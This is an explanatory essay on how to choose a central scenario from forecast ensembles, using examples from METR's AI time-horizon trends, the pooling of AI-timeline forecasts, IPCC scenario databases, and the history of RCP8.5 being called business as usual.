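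Band depth avoids the choice between scales because it depends only on whether one run lies between two others, which a logarithmic scale doesn't change. In *On the Concept of Depth for Functional Data*, López-Pintado and Romo (2006) shade the area between every pair of runs and calculate the share of these bands that contain a given run from beginning to end. The run with the highest share is the deepest, and they call it the median. In one of their examples, the hip movements of 39 children as they walk, the deepest curve is one particular child's movement.

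The original three runs tie on band depth. Each run lies inside the two bands it helps to form and leaves the third band at some point, so all three have a depth of two-thirds. López-Pintado and Romo break ties by averaging the tied curves, which here gives 2, 5.7, 15.7, again a path the model never produced.

Their generalized version counts the proportion of time that a run spends inside each band. C is between A and B in two of the three years, A is between B and C in one, and B is never between A and C. The depths are therefore 8/9 for C, 7/9 for A and 6/9 for B.

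Partial credit makes ties less common, but it also penalizes odd behaviour less. C would keep its score of 8/9 even if its compute fell to 1 in year 2, because it is already outside the band that year. In a comparison of boys' and girls' growth curves, a statistical test based on the original band depth found a clear difference (p = 0.00011), while the same test with the generalized version did not (p = 0.12). López-Pintado and Romo explain that the curves differ mainly in shape, and that average heights differ only in the last years. An AI forecaster similarly has to decide whether a one-year collapse should stop a run from counting as typical. The scikit-fda software library's documentation page *Depth and outlyingness measures* lists several such measures, including one based on distance, so a forecaster can easily check whether they agree.

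A curve boxplot ranks the members of an ensemble by depth, highlights the deepest, shades the region covered by the deepest half and marks the outliers. Mirzargar and colleagues, who invented the method, applied it to 50 simulated hurricane tracks and showed the results to about ten experts at the United States National Hurricane Center. The experts agreed that a track from the ensemble was a better representative than an average track, because it was sure to obey the physical constraints of the simulation. This was an informal consultation run by the method's inventors, so it is weak evidence that the plots help people make better decisions. But the argument about constraints does not depend on the consultation, and it applies equally to a model in which compute has to equal spending times computation per dollar.

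The ranking of hurricane tracks depended on how the researchers matched points on different tracks. Matching by time made the method more sensitive to storms that moved unusually fast or slowly, while matching by distance travelled made it more sensitive to unusual shapes and positions. AI forecasters could likewise compare their runs by calendar year or line them up at a milestone, such as the first fully automated coding system. A run that reaches the milestone late would be unusual when compared by year, but its path after the milestone could be typical.

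All of these methods pick one centre, which may be a poor summary if the runs fall into distinct groups. In the three-run example, A and C grow slowly and then jump, while B jumps and then nearly stalls. A forecaster could group similar runs, choose a medoid for each group and publish the group's share of the ensemble as its probability. With three equally likely runs, this would give "late jump" a probability of two-thirds and "early jump" one-third. Either A or C could represent the larger group, because in a group of two each run is equally far from the other.

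*From Samples to Scenarios* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting model that produces something similar directly, a fixed set of scenarios with a probability for each. During training, the model finds the scenario closest to what actually happened, adjusts it to bring it closer still, and learns to give it a high probability. A scenario's probability is thus roughly the chance that it will be the closest of the set, not the chance that events will follow it exactly, which is practically zero. Similarly, the two-thirds probability for "late jump" belongs to the group, and its representative is only an illustration.

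An actual run also has details that are due to chance. If the forecaster repeated the simulation with new random draws, the medoid might be a run with nearly the same compute but a slump in 2029 instead of 2028. Readers of the published scenario could easily mistake the 2028 slump for a prediction. Before describing such an event as part of the central scenario, the forecaster should check how many other runs include one and when it occurs.

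### When yearly medians are enough

Many users of a forecast don't need the path. If a regulator wants to know how much compute the largest model will use in 2030, the median for 2030 answers the question, and the value from an actual run would be a worse answer. In the example, C gives 3 for year 2, although the median is 4. Perez-Diaz and colleagues accept that percentiles by date are enough for tasks like this, such as setting an alarm for a furnace temperature at each minute. They also note that the developers of Chronos, a forecasting model that produced full paths, switched to quantiles in later versions and reported better accuracy and much faster results.

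The line of yearly medians also minimizes one reasonable score for the whole path, the expected sum of the absolute errors in each year, because each year's median minimizes that year's expected error. In the three-run example, the distances from the median line to the three runs add up to 17, compared with 18 for C, the best actual run. The difference is small in this case, but someone who only wants to be close on average has no reason to use an actual run instead of the medians.

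A published chart can serve both kinds of user by showing each year's percentiles as a shaded band and drawing a few runs over it. The forecaster would have to label the band and the runs clearly so that nobody mistakes the middle of the band for another run.

The pointwise median can also give the median date when a quantity first crosses a threshold, provided the quantity never falls. Perez-Diaz and colleagues list the crossing date among the questions that generally require whole paths. But a quantity that never falls, such as the largest amount of compute used for any model so far, has crossed a threshold by a given date exactly when it is above the threshold on that date. The year in which the median line reaches 10²⁸ FLOP is therefore also the median year of the first model of that size. This doesn't work for hospital beds, because occupancy falls after the peak, and it wouldn't work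 for a data centre's power demand for the same reason.

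## Which runs, trends and forecasters enter the ensemble

The median of an ensemble depends on which runs are included. If a modeller adds fifty optimistic runs to an ensemble of a hundred, the median becomes more optimistic, although nobody has learned anything about the future. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the forecaster chooses the distributions that generate the runs, so the share of runs with a given outcome represents the forecaster's own probability for it. In many other ensembles, the runs aren't drawn from chosen distributions, so the share only shows how common the outcome is among the runs included.

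### Scenarios that teams happened to submit

The scenario database of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report contains whatever modelling teams chose to submit. It has 3,131 scenarios, some of them national or limited to one sector, according to *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Database presented by Edward Byers (IIASA)*, from the IAMC, a consortium of such teams. Researchers call a collection like this an "ensemble of opportunity".

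Models and studies contribute very unevenly to the IPCC's set of climate scenarios. *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025) counts 1,202 global scenarios that passed the IPCC's quality checks and have an estimate of the resulting warming. Four models produced two-thirds of them, and one study produced almost half. More than 50 models supplied scenarios, but only 13 have any among the 1,202.

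A team may submit many scenarios for reasons unrelated to how likely they are. For example, five scenarios from a model called MESSAGE are variants that differ in how much carbon dioxide the world may emit this century, in steps of 50 billion tonnes. If the team had used steps of 10 billion, it would have had about five times as much influence on the median.

Scenarios can also be missing from an ensemble for reasons that bias it. Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues (2022), in *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights*, point out that in some ensembles only the most optimistic models reported pathways to the strictest temperature targets. The pessimistic models would have shown high costs for those targets, so without them a simple comparison across targets makes the strict ones look too cheap. They add that taking a plain median implicitly treats all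 the scenarios as equally probable, and that even a large ensemble cannot be read as a set of likelihoods.

Sognnaes and Peters tested how much the median results depend on individual models and studies by leaving out one at a time. They focused on the 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, 41 of which come from a single model, REMIND. The median scenario cuts greenhouse gas emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030, a target that governments included in the plan agreed at the 2022 climate summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. Without REMIND, the median cut rises to 50%, and the median reduction in coal use by 2050 falls from 95% to 83%. The change for coal is about as large as the difference between the 1.5°C and 2°C medians.

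The median year in which greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero is even less stable.

| Treatment of the 97 scenarios | Median net-zero year |
|---|---|
| Count every scenario equally | 2098 |
| Count every study equally | 2085 |
| Count every model equally | After 2100 |
| Leave out the largest study, ENGAGE | 2084 |
| Leave out the second-largest model, MESSAGE | 2086 |
| Leave out the largest model, REMIND | After 2100 |

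Part of the explanation is that only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero this century (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*). The median is the 49th scenario by date, the second-last to reach net zero, so removing a handful of early ones would push it past 2100. By contrast, the median year for net-zero carbon dioxide alone stays at 2052 without REMIND, because the scenarios from the two largest models happen to lie close to the middle.

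### Filters and weights

The IPCC already filters its scenarios, in effect giving some a weight of zero. For its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, it left 13 scenarios from one modelling group out of the emissions statistics because their emissions were almost identical. Guivarch and colleagues warn that filtering can remove scenarios that look inappropriate but show an unlikely, dangerous future or a sudden break with the past.

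Beath and colleagues give each scenario a continuous weight, R × Q ÷ D, instead of a weight of either zero or one. R measures how relevant the scenario is to the question, and Q measures its quality, such as how well its opening years match real data. Both lie between 0 and 1. D is at least 1 and grows with the scenario's similarity to others in the ensemble. If D were the number of near-copies, ten copies would each get a tenth of the weight and together count as one scenario.

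Beath and colleagues judged how similar scenarios were by comparing their emissions, economic growth, energy use and methods of cutting emissions. Giving similar scenarios less weight moved the median net-zero year for greenhouse gases from 2098 to 2088. Among the 50 scenarios that reach net zero this century, the median moved only from 2071 to 2068. The large models and studies kept most of their influence, as an index of concentration fell by 8% to 11% for the 1.5°C group.

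The median still shifted to an earlier year when Beath and colleagues varied the settings of their similarity measure. But giving every model equal weight, as Sognnaes and Peters did, shifts the same median to a later year. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the kind of weighting used.

Better formulas may not settle this. A polling firm with too many pensioners in its sample can reduce their weight because it knows what share of the population they make up. Sognnaes and Peters point out that nobody knows the target population for scenarios, which could be every scenario ever published or every plausible one, including those no team has modelled. Researchers who weight climate models can at least check them against past observations, but models of the economy and energy system have no agreed test of this kind.

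Weights can also introduce biases. A formula that gives unusual scenarios more weight will favour some that are unusual because they are barely realistic, and it cannot make up for missing scenarios. Beath and colleagues also worry that people could choose weights to suit "a preferred narrative", so they want every weighting scheme published with its justification. Sognnaes and Peters would go further and have the IPCC rely less on medians, reporting the full range of outcomes and how they depend on each model's assumptions.

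A forecaster who still wants a median can at least recalculate it without the largest contributor. If the median changes by a decade, readers should know before they plan around it.

### Choosing the trend window

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend also chooses which past observations to fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives different doubling times for time horizons on coding tasks depending on the year in which the fit begins. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon at the time, 320 minutes. The last column below shows that figure projected forward two years, using 320 × 2^(730 / doubling time in days).

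| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | 1,600 hours |

Assuming a 40-hour work week, the projections range from less than two to forty weeks of work. A forecaster could publish any of them as the "current trend", and a reader who saw only that chart couldn't tell that the others existed.

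A shorter window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it includes fewer models, so noise and single unusual releases affect the fit more. In the personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov estimated a doubling time of 45.5 days from six months of data in early 2026. A time horizon of 320 minutes growing at that rate for two years would reach about 360,000 hours, or 180 years of full-time work. Hardly anyone would publish this as a central scenario, but the method is the same as for the other three.

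The uncertainty interval around a single fit does not account for the choice of window. The same newsletter reports that METR updated its estimates on 20 February, putting the doubling time since 2023 at 122.6 days, with an interval from 99.6 to 149.1 days. Starting from 320 minutes, a doubling time of 99.6 days gives about 860 hours after two years, and one of 149.1 days gives about 160 hours. The longest window gives 70 hours and the shortest gives 1,600, both outside this range.

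The choice of test tasks also affects the projection. In January METR replaced its earlier set of tasks with a larger one. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that this shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Together, these revisions raise the two-year projection from about 103 hours to about 255, without any new model. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed from the 195.8 days measured on the old tasks.

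In March 2026, another correction by METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. This matters much less than the choice of window. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays reaching any given level by 29 days on the fastest of the three trends and by 63 days on the slowest. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, gives METR's doubling times as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, both close to the January values.

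Early evidence in 2026 favoured the shorter windows. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after making forecasts for the year, the author considered them much too conservative. But one revision is weak evidence, and METR acknowledges that relatively few of its January tasks are beyond the newest models, which makes the most recent part of the trend the hardest to measure.

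A forecaster with a theory of why growth changed can use it to decide which period's trend to extrapolate, rather than choosing by eye. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts) accounts for a sizable fraction of compute spending. One year at the fast rate followed by one at the slow rate would raise the time horizon from 320 minutes to 160 hours. That projection could still be wrong, but critics can examine the reasoning behind it.

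A forecaster can also combine several trends in an ensemble, but duplicates are again a problem. The median of the three projections in the table is 255 hours. If the forecaster adds a fourth, based on the newsletter's own estimate of a 100-day doubling time since 2024, the median falls somewhere between 255 and 840 hours. The fourth projection could therefore more than triple the central figure, even though it is only another estimate of the fast trend from nearly the same data.

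### Pooling forecasters who disagree

Combining several people's forecasts also requires choosing whose to include and how to combine them. Suppose two forecasters have symmetric, bell-shaped distributions for the date of an AI milestone. Dana's median is 2028, and she gives an 80% chance that the date falls within three years of it. Femi's median is 2050, with the same spread.

One way to pool the two forecasts is to average their quantiles. Their medians average to 2039, their 10th percentiles to 2036 and their 90th percentiles to 2042. The pooled forecast is as narrow as either original, but it is centred on a date that both Dana and Femi consider almost impossible.

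The alternative is to average their probabilities. The pooled chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date is then halfway between Dana's and Femi's. The pooled distribution has two humps, with an 80% interval from about 2026 to 2052. The chance that the milestone arrives between 2036 and 2042 is about 0.03%, compared with 80% under quantile averaging.

The median is still 2039, but it has little meaning because the pooled cumulative probability stays very close to 50% between the two peaks. Almost any date from the mid-2030s to the early 2040s would be about as good a choice. Giving Dana 60% of the weight would move the median to 2030, and giving Dana 40% would move it to 2048. Quantile averaging is far less sensitive to the weights, with a median that moves only from about 2037 to 2041, but neither forecaster expects anything to happen in those years.

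Averaging quantiles makes more sense when forecasters agree about how the world works and differ only because of small estimation errors. Two engineers who measured the same quantity with imperfect instruments would reasonably settle on a value in between. Dana and Femi probably disagree about something more basic, such as whether present methods can reach the milestone at all. A compromise between their dates is therefore unlikely to be right, though one of them may be roughly right.

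Quantile averages have two other drawbacks for AI timelines. First, they depend on the scale used. Measured from 2026, Dana's median is 2 years away and Femi's is 24. Averaging the years gives 13, or 2039, while averaging their logarithms gives about 7 years, or 2033. Second, a forecaster who gives "never" more than a 10% chance has no finite 90th percentile to average, whereas averaging probabilities still works.

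Averaging forecasters' probabilities seems the better default for long-range AI forecasts. The combined distribution is wide when forecasters disagree, and its peaks show where each camp's estimates cluster. But it can be too wide, because it adds the disagreement between forecasters to the uncertainty each of them already expressed. Many surveys, including the Forecasting Research Institute's, instead report the median answer to each question, which follows whichever camp has more members.

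### The case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that because experts continue to disagree about when AI will transform the world, everyone should have a broad probability distribution over the date. He argues that anyone with a narrow forecast must believe that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. He considers this unreasonable, especially when the experts come from different fields and have evidence that no one person can fully judge.

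Ord also observes that many experts have broad distributions, even those with a reputation for being on one side. His example is the forecasts Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. He thinks people "could do a lot worse" than a mixture of the three, which averages their probabilities. Since then, Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

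Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He doubts that any single number can usefully summarize a range this wide. He thinks that almost everyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean something like three to five years. In a more recent forecast, Kokotajlo puts a 28% chance on the current presidential term, 35% on the next, and 37% on all later terms together. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would similarly ignore most of the probability.

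One of several objections to Ord's essay comes from readers who accept its broad distribution but would still concentrate on early dates. They argue that work aimed at the next few years can have more effect, because the world will have changed less by then and fewer plans will be obsolete. This objection concerns how people should act on a forecast, so it doesn't challenge Ord's distribution.

Others object that the milestone, transformative AI, is too imprecise. Ord's examples include AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and a doubling of the rate of technological progress. These could happen years apart, so some of the forecast's width may come from mixing several questions. Ord replied that a more precise milestone would need a further forecast to connect it to the dangers people care about.

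Definitions can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Pooling both as "AGI forecasts" would give a very wide distribution even if the researchers all agreed with each other. But they also find that substantial disagreement remains when people use the same definition and have the same information, even among people with similar training in the same organisation. Ord's conclusion therefore does not depend entirely on vague terms.

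Agreement among forecasters can be misleading if they adjust their forecasts towards one another's before publishing. If ten people each move their median halfway towards the group's average, the spread between their medians halves, although they have learned only one another's opinions. Their individual distributions should also widen, but a reader who saw only the medians would think the experts were converging on the truth. At least one forecaster deliberately publishes numbers closer to the view he held before deferring to others, to avoid a cascade of deference. Anyone who pools forecasts should ask whether they were made before or after such adjustments.

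Ord's argument also depends on who counts as an informed peer. The people who publish AI timelines are mostly those who think the question is worth years of work, and they too are an ensemble of opportunity. This seems a good reason to keep the distribution broad, but not to trust the exact median of any list of experts.

### Agreement between forecasts that share assumptions

Agreement between forecasters is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. If the errors of n equally accurate forecasts all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more forecasters at that correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is two.

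AI forecasts can be correlated for many reasons. Several forecasters may fit their models to METR's time horizons, so a revision like the one in January would move all their dates together. If they all assume that spending on chips will keep growing, an investment slump would make them all wrong in the same direction. Neither equal weighting nor a sophisticated pooling formula helps with this.

Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They think this consistency across "independent methods" strengthens the signal, but acknowledge that all the methods share significant limitations. It is doubtful that the methods are independent, because survey respondents and market traders can read the compute models, and they all see the same new AI systems. Their agreement on the direction is some evidence for earlier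 dates, but probably much weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

As a remedy, they want outside researchers to carry out the adversarial testing, publish how much results change with each assumption, and systematically compare predictions with outcomes. They want this work spread over universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, and want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also recommend bringing in econometricians, historians of technology and other specialists, because current forecasts rely on a narrow set of methods.

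Their own report shows how hard independence is to achieve. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, with human researchers directing and reviewing the work, and the people thanked for feedback include Kokotajlo and Cotra, whose forecasts are part of the field under review. Neither fact makes the recommendations wrong, but an outside check would be more informative if the people doing it used different data and had no part in the original forecasts.

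## How RCP8.5 came to be called business as usual

Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) published RCP8.5 in 2011. It came from the high end of an ensemble of scenarios, but for years many readers took it for the expected future. In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 had become implausible.

### A pathway with a strong signal

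"RCP" stands for Representative Concentration Pathway. The four pathways, RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, are named for the radiative forcing each reaches in 2100, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Radiative forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other human influences cause in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it loses to space.

Climate modellers needed these pathways by 2010 to run simulations for the IPCC's next report, due in 2013. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, explains that researchers saved time by choosing the levels of forcing first. They took examples from published scenarios and left consistent accounts of population, economic growth and technology for later. Those accounts, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), came out in 2017, about five years later than planned. Until then, climate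 modellers had four levels of forcing but no common assumptions for judging how likely each one was.

The modellers also wanted the pathways to be far apart. Every simulation contains natural variability, such as runs of warm or cold years, which can hide the effect of greenhouse gases. If the effect is proportional to the forcing and the variability stays the same, the effect in 2100 is 3.3 times as large under RCP8.5 as under RCP2.6. Averaging n simulations reduces the variability by a factor of √n, so a modeller would need about eleven times as many simulations under RCP2.6 to see the effect equally clearly. Because each simulation takes so much computing time, this is a good reason to include a high pathway.

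*How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) gives continuity as another reason. The "business-as-usual" scenario in the IPCC's first report, from 1990, had a forcing of 10 W/m² in 2100, and a new pathway near that level let modellers compare their results with those of earlier decades. Both reasons applied whether or not anyone thought RCP8.5 was likely.

RCP8.5's forcing was at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available that assumed no climate policy, and at about the 98th percentile of all available scenarios. Around 40 published scenarios had a similar level of forcing. The 90th percentile meant that modellers who assumed no climate policy had usually arrived at lower emissions. It did not mean there was a 10% chance of higher forcing, because the scenarios were gathered from whatever studies existed and were not a random sample of possible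 futures.

### One no-policy case among four

The label "business as usual" came from RCP8.5's developers. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the scenario as a "relatively conservative business as usual case" and, in its conclusions, as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Both phrases compare RCP8.5 with the rest of the literature, and they leave room for business-as-usual scenarios with lower emissions. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer about what he meant. "Conservative" apparently refers to slow technical progress, but readers could easily take it to mean that the estimate was on the low side.

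RCP8.5 also departs from past trends. Its population reaches 12 billion in 2100, income per person grows slowly and coal use rises nearly tenfold. Energy use per dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, compared with about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. After a century, the economy uses about 65% more energy per dollar than it would at the historical rate (0.995^100 ÷ 0.99^100 ≈ 1.65). A reader who took "business as usual" to mean that past trends continue would therefore expect a more efficient economy than the one in RCP8.5.

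The make-up of the set encouraged people to read RCP8.5 as business as usual. The model runs behind RCP2.6, RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 all included policies to cut emissions, and only RCP8.5 had none. The paper that introduced the set mentioned that RCP6.0 could pass for a medium scenario without climate policy, but readers needed some knowledge of the literature to know this. RCP8.5 was therefore the obvious choice for anyone who wanted to show a world without climate policy. It was then easy to go from calling it "a no-policy scenario" to calling it "the no-policy scenario", and from there to treating it as what would happen if governments did nothing.

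The previous set of scenarios, published by the IPCC in 2000, was designed to prevent this. None of them included climate policy, and the report emphasized four so that users would not pick a middle one as the most likely. The report called a single "business-as-usual" scenario "neither desirable nor possible". The RCPs were also a set of four with no middle, but they included cases both with and without climate policy, which gave readers another way to single one out.

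The later argument was partly about what the label meant. Pielke and Ritchie define a business-as-usual scenario as the most likely future in the absence of action to change it. They hold that the IPCC itself gave RCP8.5 this status without ever judging whether the scenario was likely. Under their definition, Riahi's "high-emission business as usual" hardly makes sense, because there can be only one most likely future. Others used the label more loosely. *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes a 2021 statement by Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, that describing RCP8.5 as a "business-as-usual" pathway with continued reliance on fossil fuels and no climate policies "remains 100% accurate". That is defensible if the label means only that governments adopt no climate policy, but most people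 would probably take it to mean more.

### How far the label spread

Hausfather reports that "hundreds" of papers called RCP8.5 business as usual in the years after the IPCC's 2013 report. He attributes this partly to a breakdown in communication between energy system modellers, who knew how the scenario compared with others in the literature, and the climate modellers who used it.

In the best-known count, Pielke and Ritchie used Google Scholar to find more than 8,500 papers that used RCP8.5 or its successor between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021, or about 16 a day. Almost 7,200 of them used RCP8.5 itself. The count shows how much research depended on the scenario, but not how much of that research was misleading, because it would include a paper that clearly presented RCP8.5 as a worst case.

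In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate of warming under RCP8.5 was 4.3°C by 2081–2100, relative to pre-industrial times. A study that calculates flood damage at that level of warming makes a conditional claim, which can be sound. But when the study or its press release calls the scenario business as usual, readers are likely to take the result as the damage to expect unless governments act. Pielke and Ritchie argue that many of the thousands of papers using RCP8.5 projected impacts considerably more extreme than the likely course of emissions would justify, and that press releases and news reports left out any caveats the papers included.

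Pielke and Ritchie also trace the error into policy and business. The US government used scenarios from the IPCC's reports to estimate its social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars done by one more tonne of emissions. Companies selling "climate intelligence", an industry the pair value at $40 billion, built products for governments and investors on the RCPs. Neither example shows how much the error changed any particular decision, which would be much harder to measure.

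Claims about the benefits of climate policy were also unreliable when they credited policy with the difference in damage between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5, because different teams had built the two pathways with different assumptions. Some of the gap in emissions comes from RCP8.5's larger population and slower technical progress, which have nothing to do with climate policy. The guidance for the RCP database warned against reading the differences as effects of policy, and the researchers who planned the RCPs wrote that RCP8.5 "cannot be used" as a no-policy reference for the other three. Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, call such comparisons illogical.

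Riahi and colleagues made the comparison properly by keeping RCP8.5's population, economy and technology and adding limits on emissions. In their model, the world emits about 7,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century without policy. It would have to avoid about 40% of that to hold forcing to 6 W/m², 60% for 4.5 and 87% for 2.6. These figures isolate the effect of policy, but only for a world that would otherwise burn enormous amounts of coal. Riahi and colleagues point out that a different starting scenario would have led to different measures and costs.

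A baseline that is too high can therefore make policy look both more valuable and more expensive, because the model counts the benefit of preventing emissions that would not have happened and the cost of removing them. Pielke and Ritchie attribute part of the heavy use of "negative emissions" in low-carbon scenarios to this. These are technologies that take carbon dioxide out of the air, and many are still speculative. In their account, the scenarios need these technologies to offset emissions from coal that nobody will burn.

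### The case against the coal

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi (2017) questioned whether the coal in RCP8.5 could be supplied. In the scenario, the world returns to coal as conventional oil becomes scarce, and even turns coal into liquid fuel for vehicles. They argued that projections like this came from counting all the coal in the ground, much of which may be uneconomical to mine. After correcting for this, they considered RCP8.5 and similar scenarios "exceptionally unlikely". Modelling experts told E&E News for *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* that even fossil fuel companies thought such emissions would be difficult to reach.

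Other no-policy scenarios also assumed plentiful coal. Pielke and Ritchie note that in the most environmentally friendly of the later SSP baselines, coal use does not fall below current levels until after 2080. They call this assumption "a single point of failure". If they are right, RCP8.5's ranking at the 90th percentile was a poor guide to how extreme it was, because the scenarios it was ranked against were also too high.

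RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, reached the same forcing through very different assumptions. Its population peaks around 2050 and returns to roughly today's size by 2100, while the economy grows very fast. Coal becomes the main fuel for the world's cars. Of the five socioeconomic pathways modellers tried, only this one could produce high enough emissions for that forcing. An intermediate pathway without climate policy gave about 6.5 W/m².

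Detlef van Vuuren, who led the paper that introduced the RCPs, gave Hausfather a statistical reason to expect something closer to that level. Very high emissions require several conditions at once, such as rapid population growth and heavy coal use, whereas many different combinations lead to 6 or 7 W/m². Suppose emissions depend on four independent factors, each with a one in three chance of being high. All four are high in only 1 of 81 cases, but exactly two are high in 24 of 81. Real factors are not independent, so the extremes are probably less rare than this, but the middle should still be more common.

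Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the criticism to a much wider audience in a 2020 commentary in *Nature*. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and wrote that the world of RCP8.5 "becomes increasingly implausible with every passing year". Clean energy was getting cheaper, and global coal use had stopped growing. Such a world had been easier to imagine in 2011, after a decade in which annual carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by almost half.

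Experts disagreed about how likely RCP8.5 was. According to Hausfather, one group of energy specialists gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. Many governments already had climate policies, so the overall chance would have been lower. But a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century at 35%. Neither figure would make RCP8.5 the most likely future or the median one.

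### Cumulative emissions and feedbacks

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues (2020) defended RCP8.5 by comparing total emissions over time rather than yearly emissions, which is sensible because warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted. According to a summary by TABLE, RCP8.5 matched total emissions between 2005 and 2020 better than the other three RCPs did. It was also the best match for projected totals up to 2030, both under policies already in place and when policies that governments had only announced were included. By 2050, both projections fell about halfway between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5.

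A match with cumulative emissions over fifteen years is weak evidence about 2100, because the totals on different paths separate slowly. If emissions stay constant on one path and grow by 1.1% a year on another, enough to triple in a century, the growing path has produced only 8% more in total after 15 years, although its annual emissions are 18% higher. After 95 years, its total is about 75% higher and its annual emissions are almost three times as high.

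Hausfather and Peters replied to Schwalm and colleagues that the close match owed much to emissions from changes in land use, such as clearing forests, and that projected emissions from fossil fuels alone were well below RCP8.5. Later data support them. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s but have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

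Schwalm and colleagues also pointed to feedbacks, in which warming releases more greenhouse gases. If feedbacks are strong, lower human emissions could produce the concentrations in RCP8.5. Hausfather reports that when researchers gave climate models the emissions behind RCP8.5 and let the models calculate concentrations, forcing averaged about 0.25 W/m² higher. That is about an eighth of the difference between the intermediate no-policy pathway and 8.5. Newer models may include stronger feedbacks, for example from thawing permafrost, but on this evidence the effect is too small to turn a medium emissions scenario into RCP8.5.

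The argument from cumulative emissions therefore shows that RCP8.5 was a usable approximation for the near term. The choice of pathway may not matter much for studies that extend only to 2030. But most of the dispute was about damage later in the century, where the argument is much weaker.

### High-end runs and local planning

A better defence of RCP8.5 accepts that it was never the expected future. A reader commenting on RealClimate (2020) agreed that people were misusing the scenario but thought, as engineers do, that planners have to consider what happens if things go badly. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt has also argued that high-end scenarios are important, and McSweeney and colleagues note that some risks appear only at higher levels of warming.

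Local planners often have reason to look at such cases. A city that would lose far more from a flood barrier that is too low than from one that is too high should plan for more warming than the median, just as a planner who has to be ready before an AI milestone arrives should plan for an earlier date than the median.

High warming is also possible without RCP8.5's emissions, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) calculate that a new medium scenario, based on current policies, leads to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with a 90% range from 2.1°C to 3.7°C and about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. For the new high scenario they give 3.3°C, with a range from 2.5°C to 4.4°C. A city can still use a simulation of RCP8.5 to study what 4°C would do to its rivers, whatever combination of emissions and climate response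 causes that warming.

But the city cannot learn from a high-end run how likely that outcome is. If officials think it is the expected case, they may add a safety margin on top of it and spend money they need elsewhere. The planner's argument therefore supports keeping the simulations and dropping the label. Some advisers tried to explain the distinction to their users. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, which provides climate information in western Canada, reviewed the dispute for its readers in *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021).

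Riahi and colleagues used the phrase "business as usual" in 2011. In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC stated that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 are not typical business-as-usual projections.

### What the retirement says about progress

The new scenarios that Van Vuuren and colleagues published in April 2026 include no successor to SSP5-8.5 at the same level. They write that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", and cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

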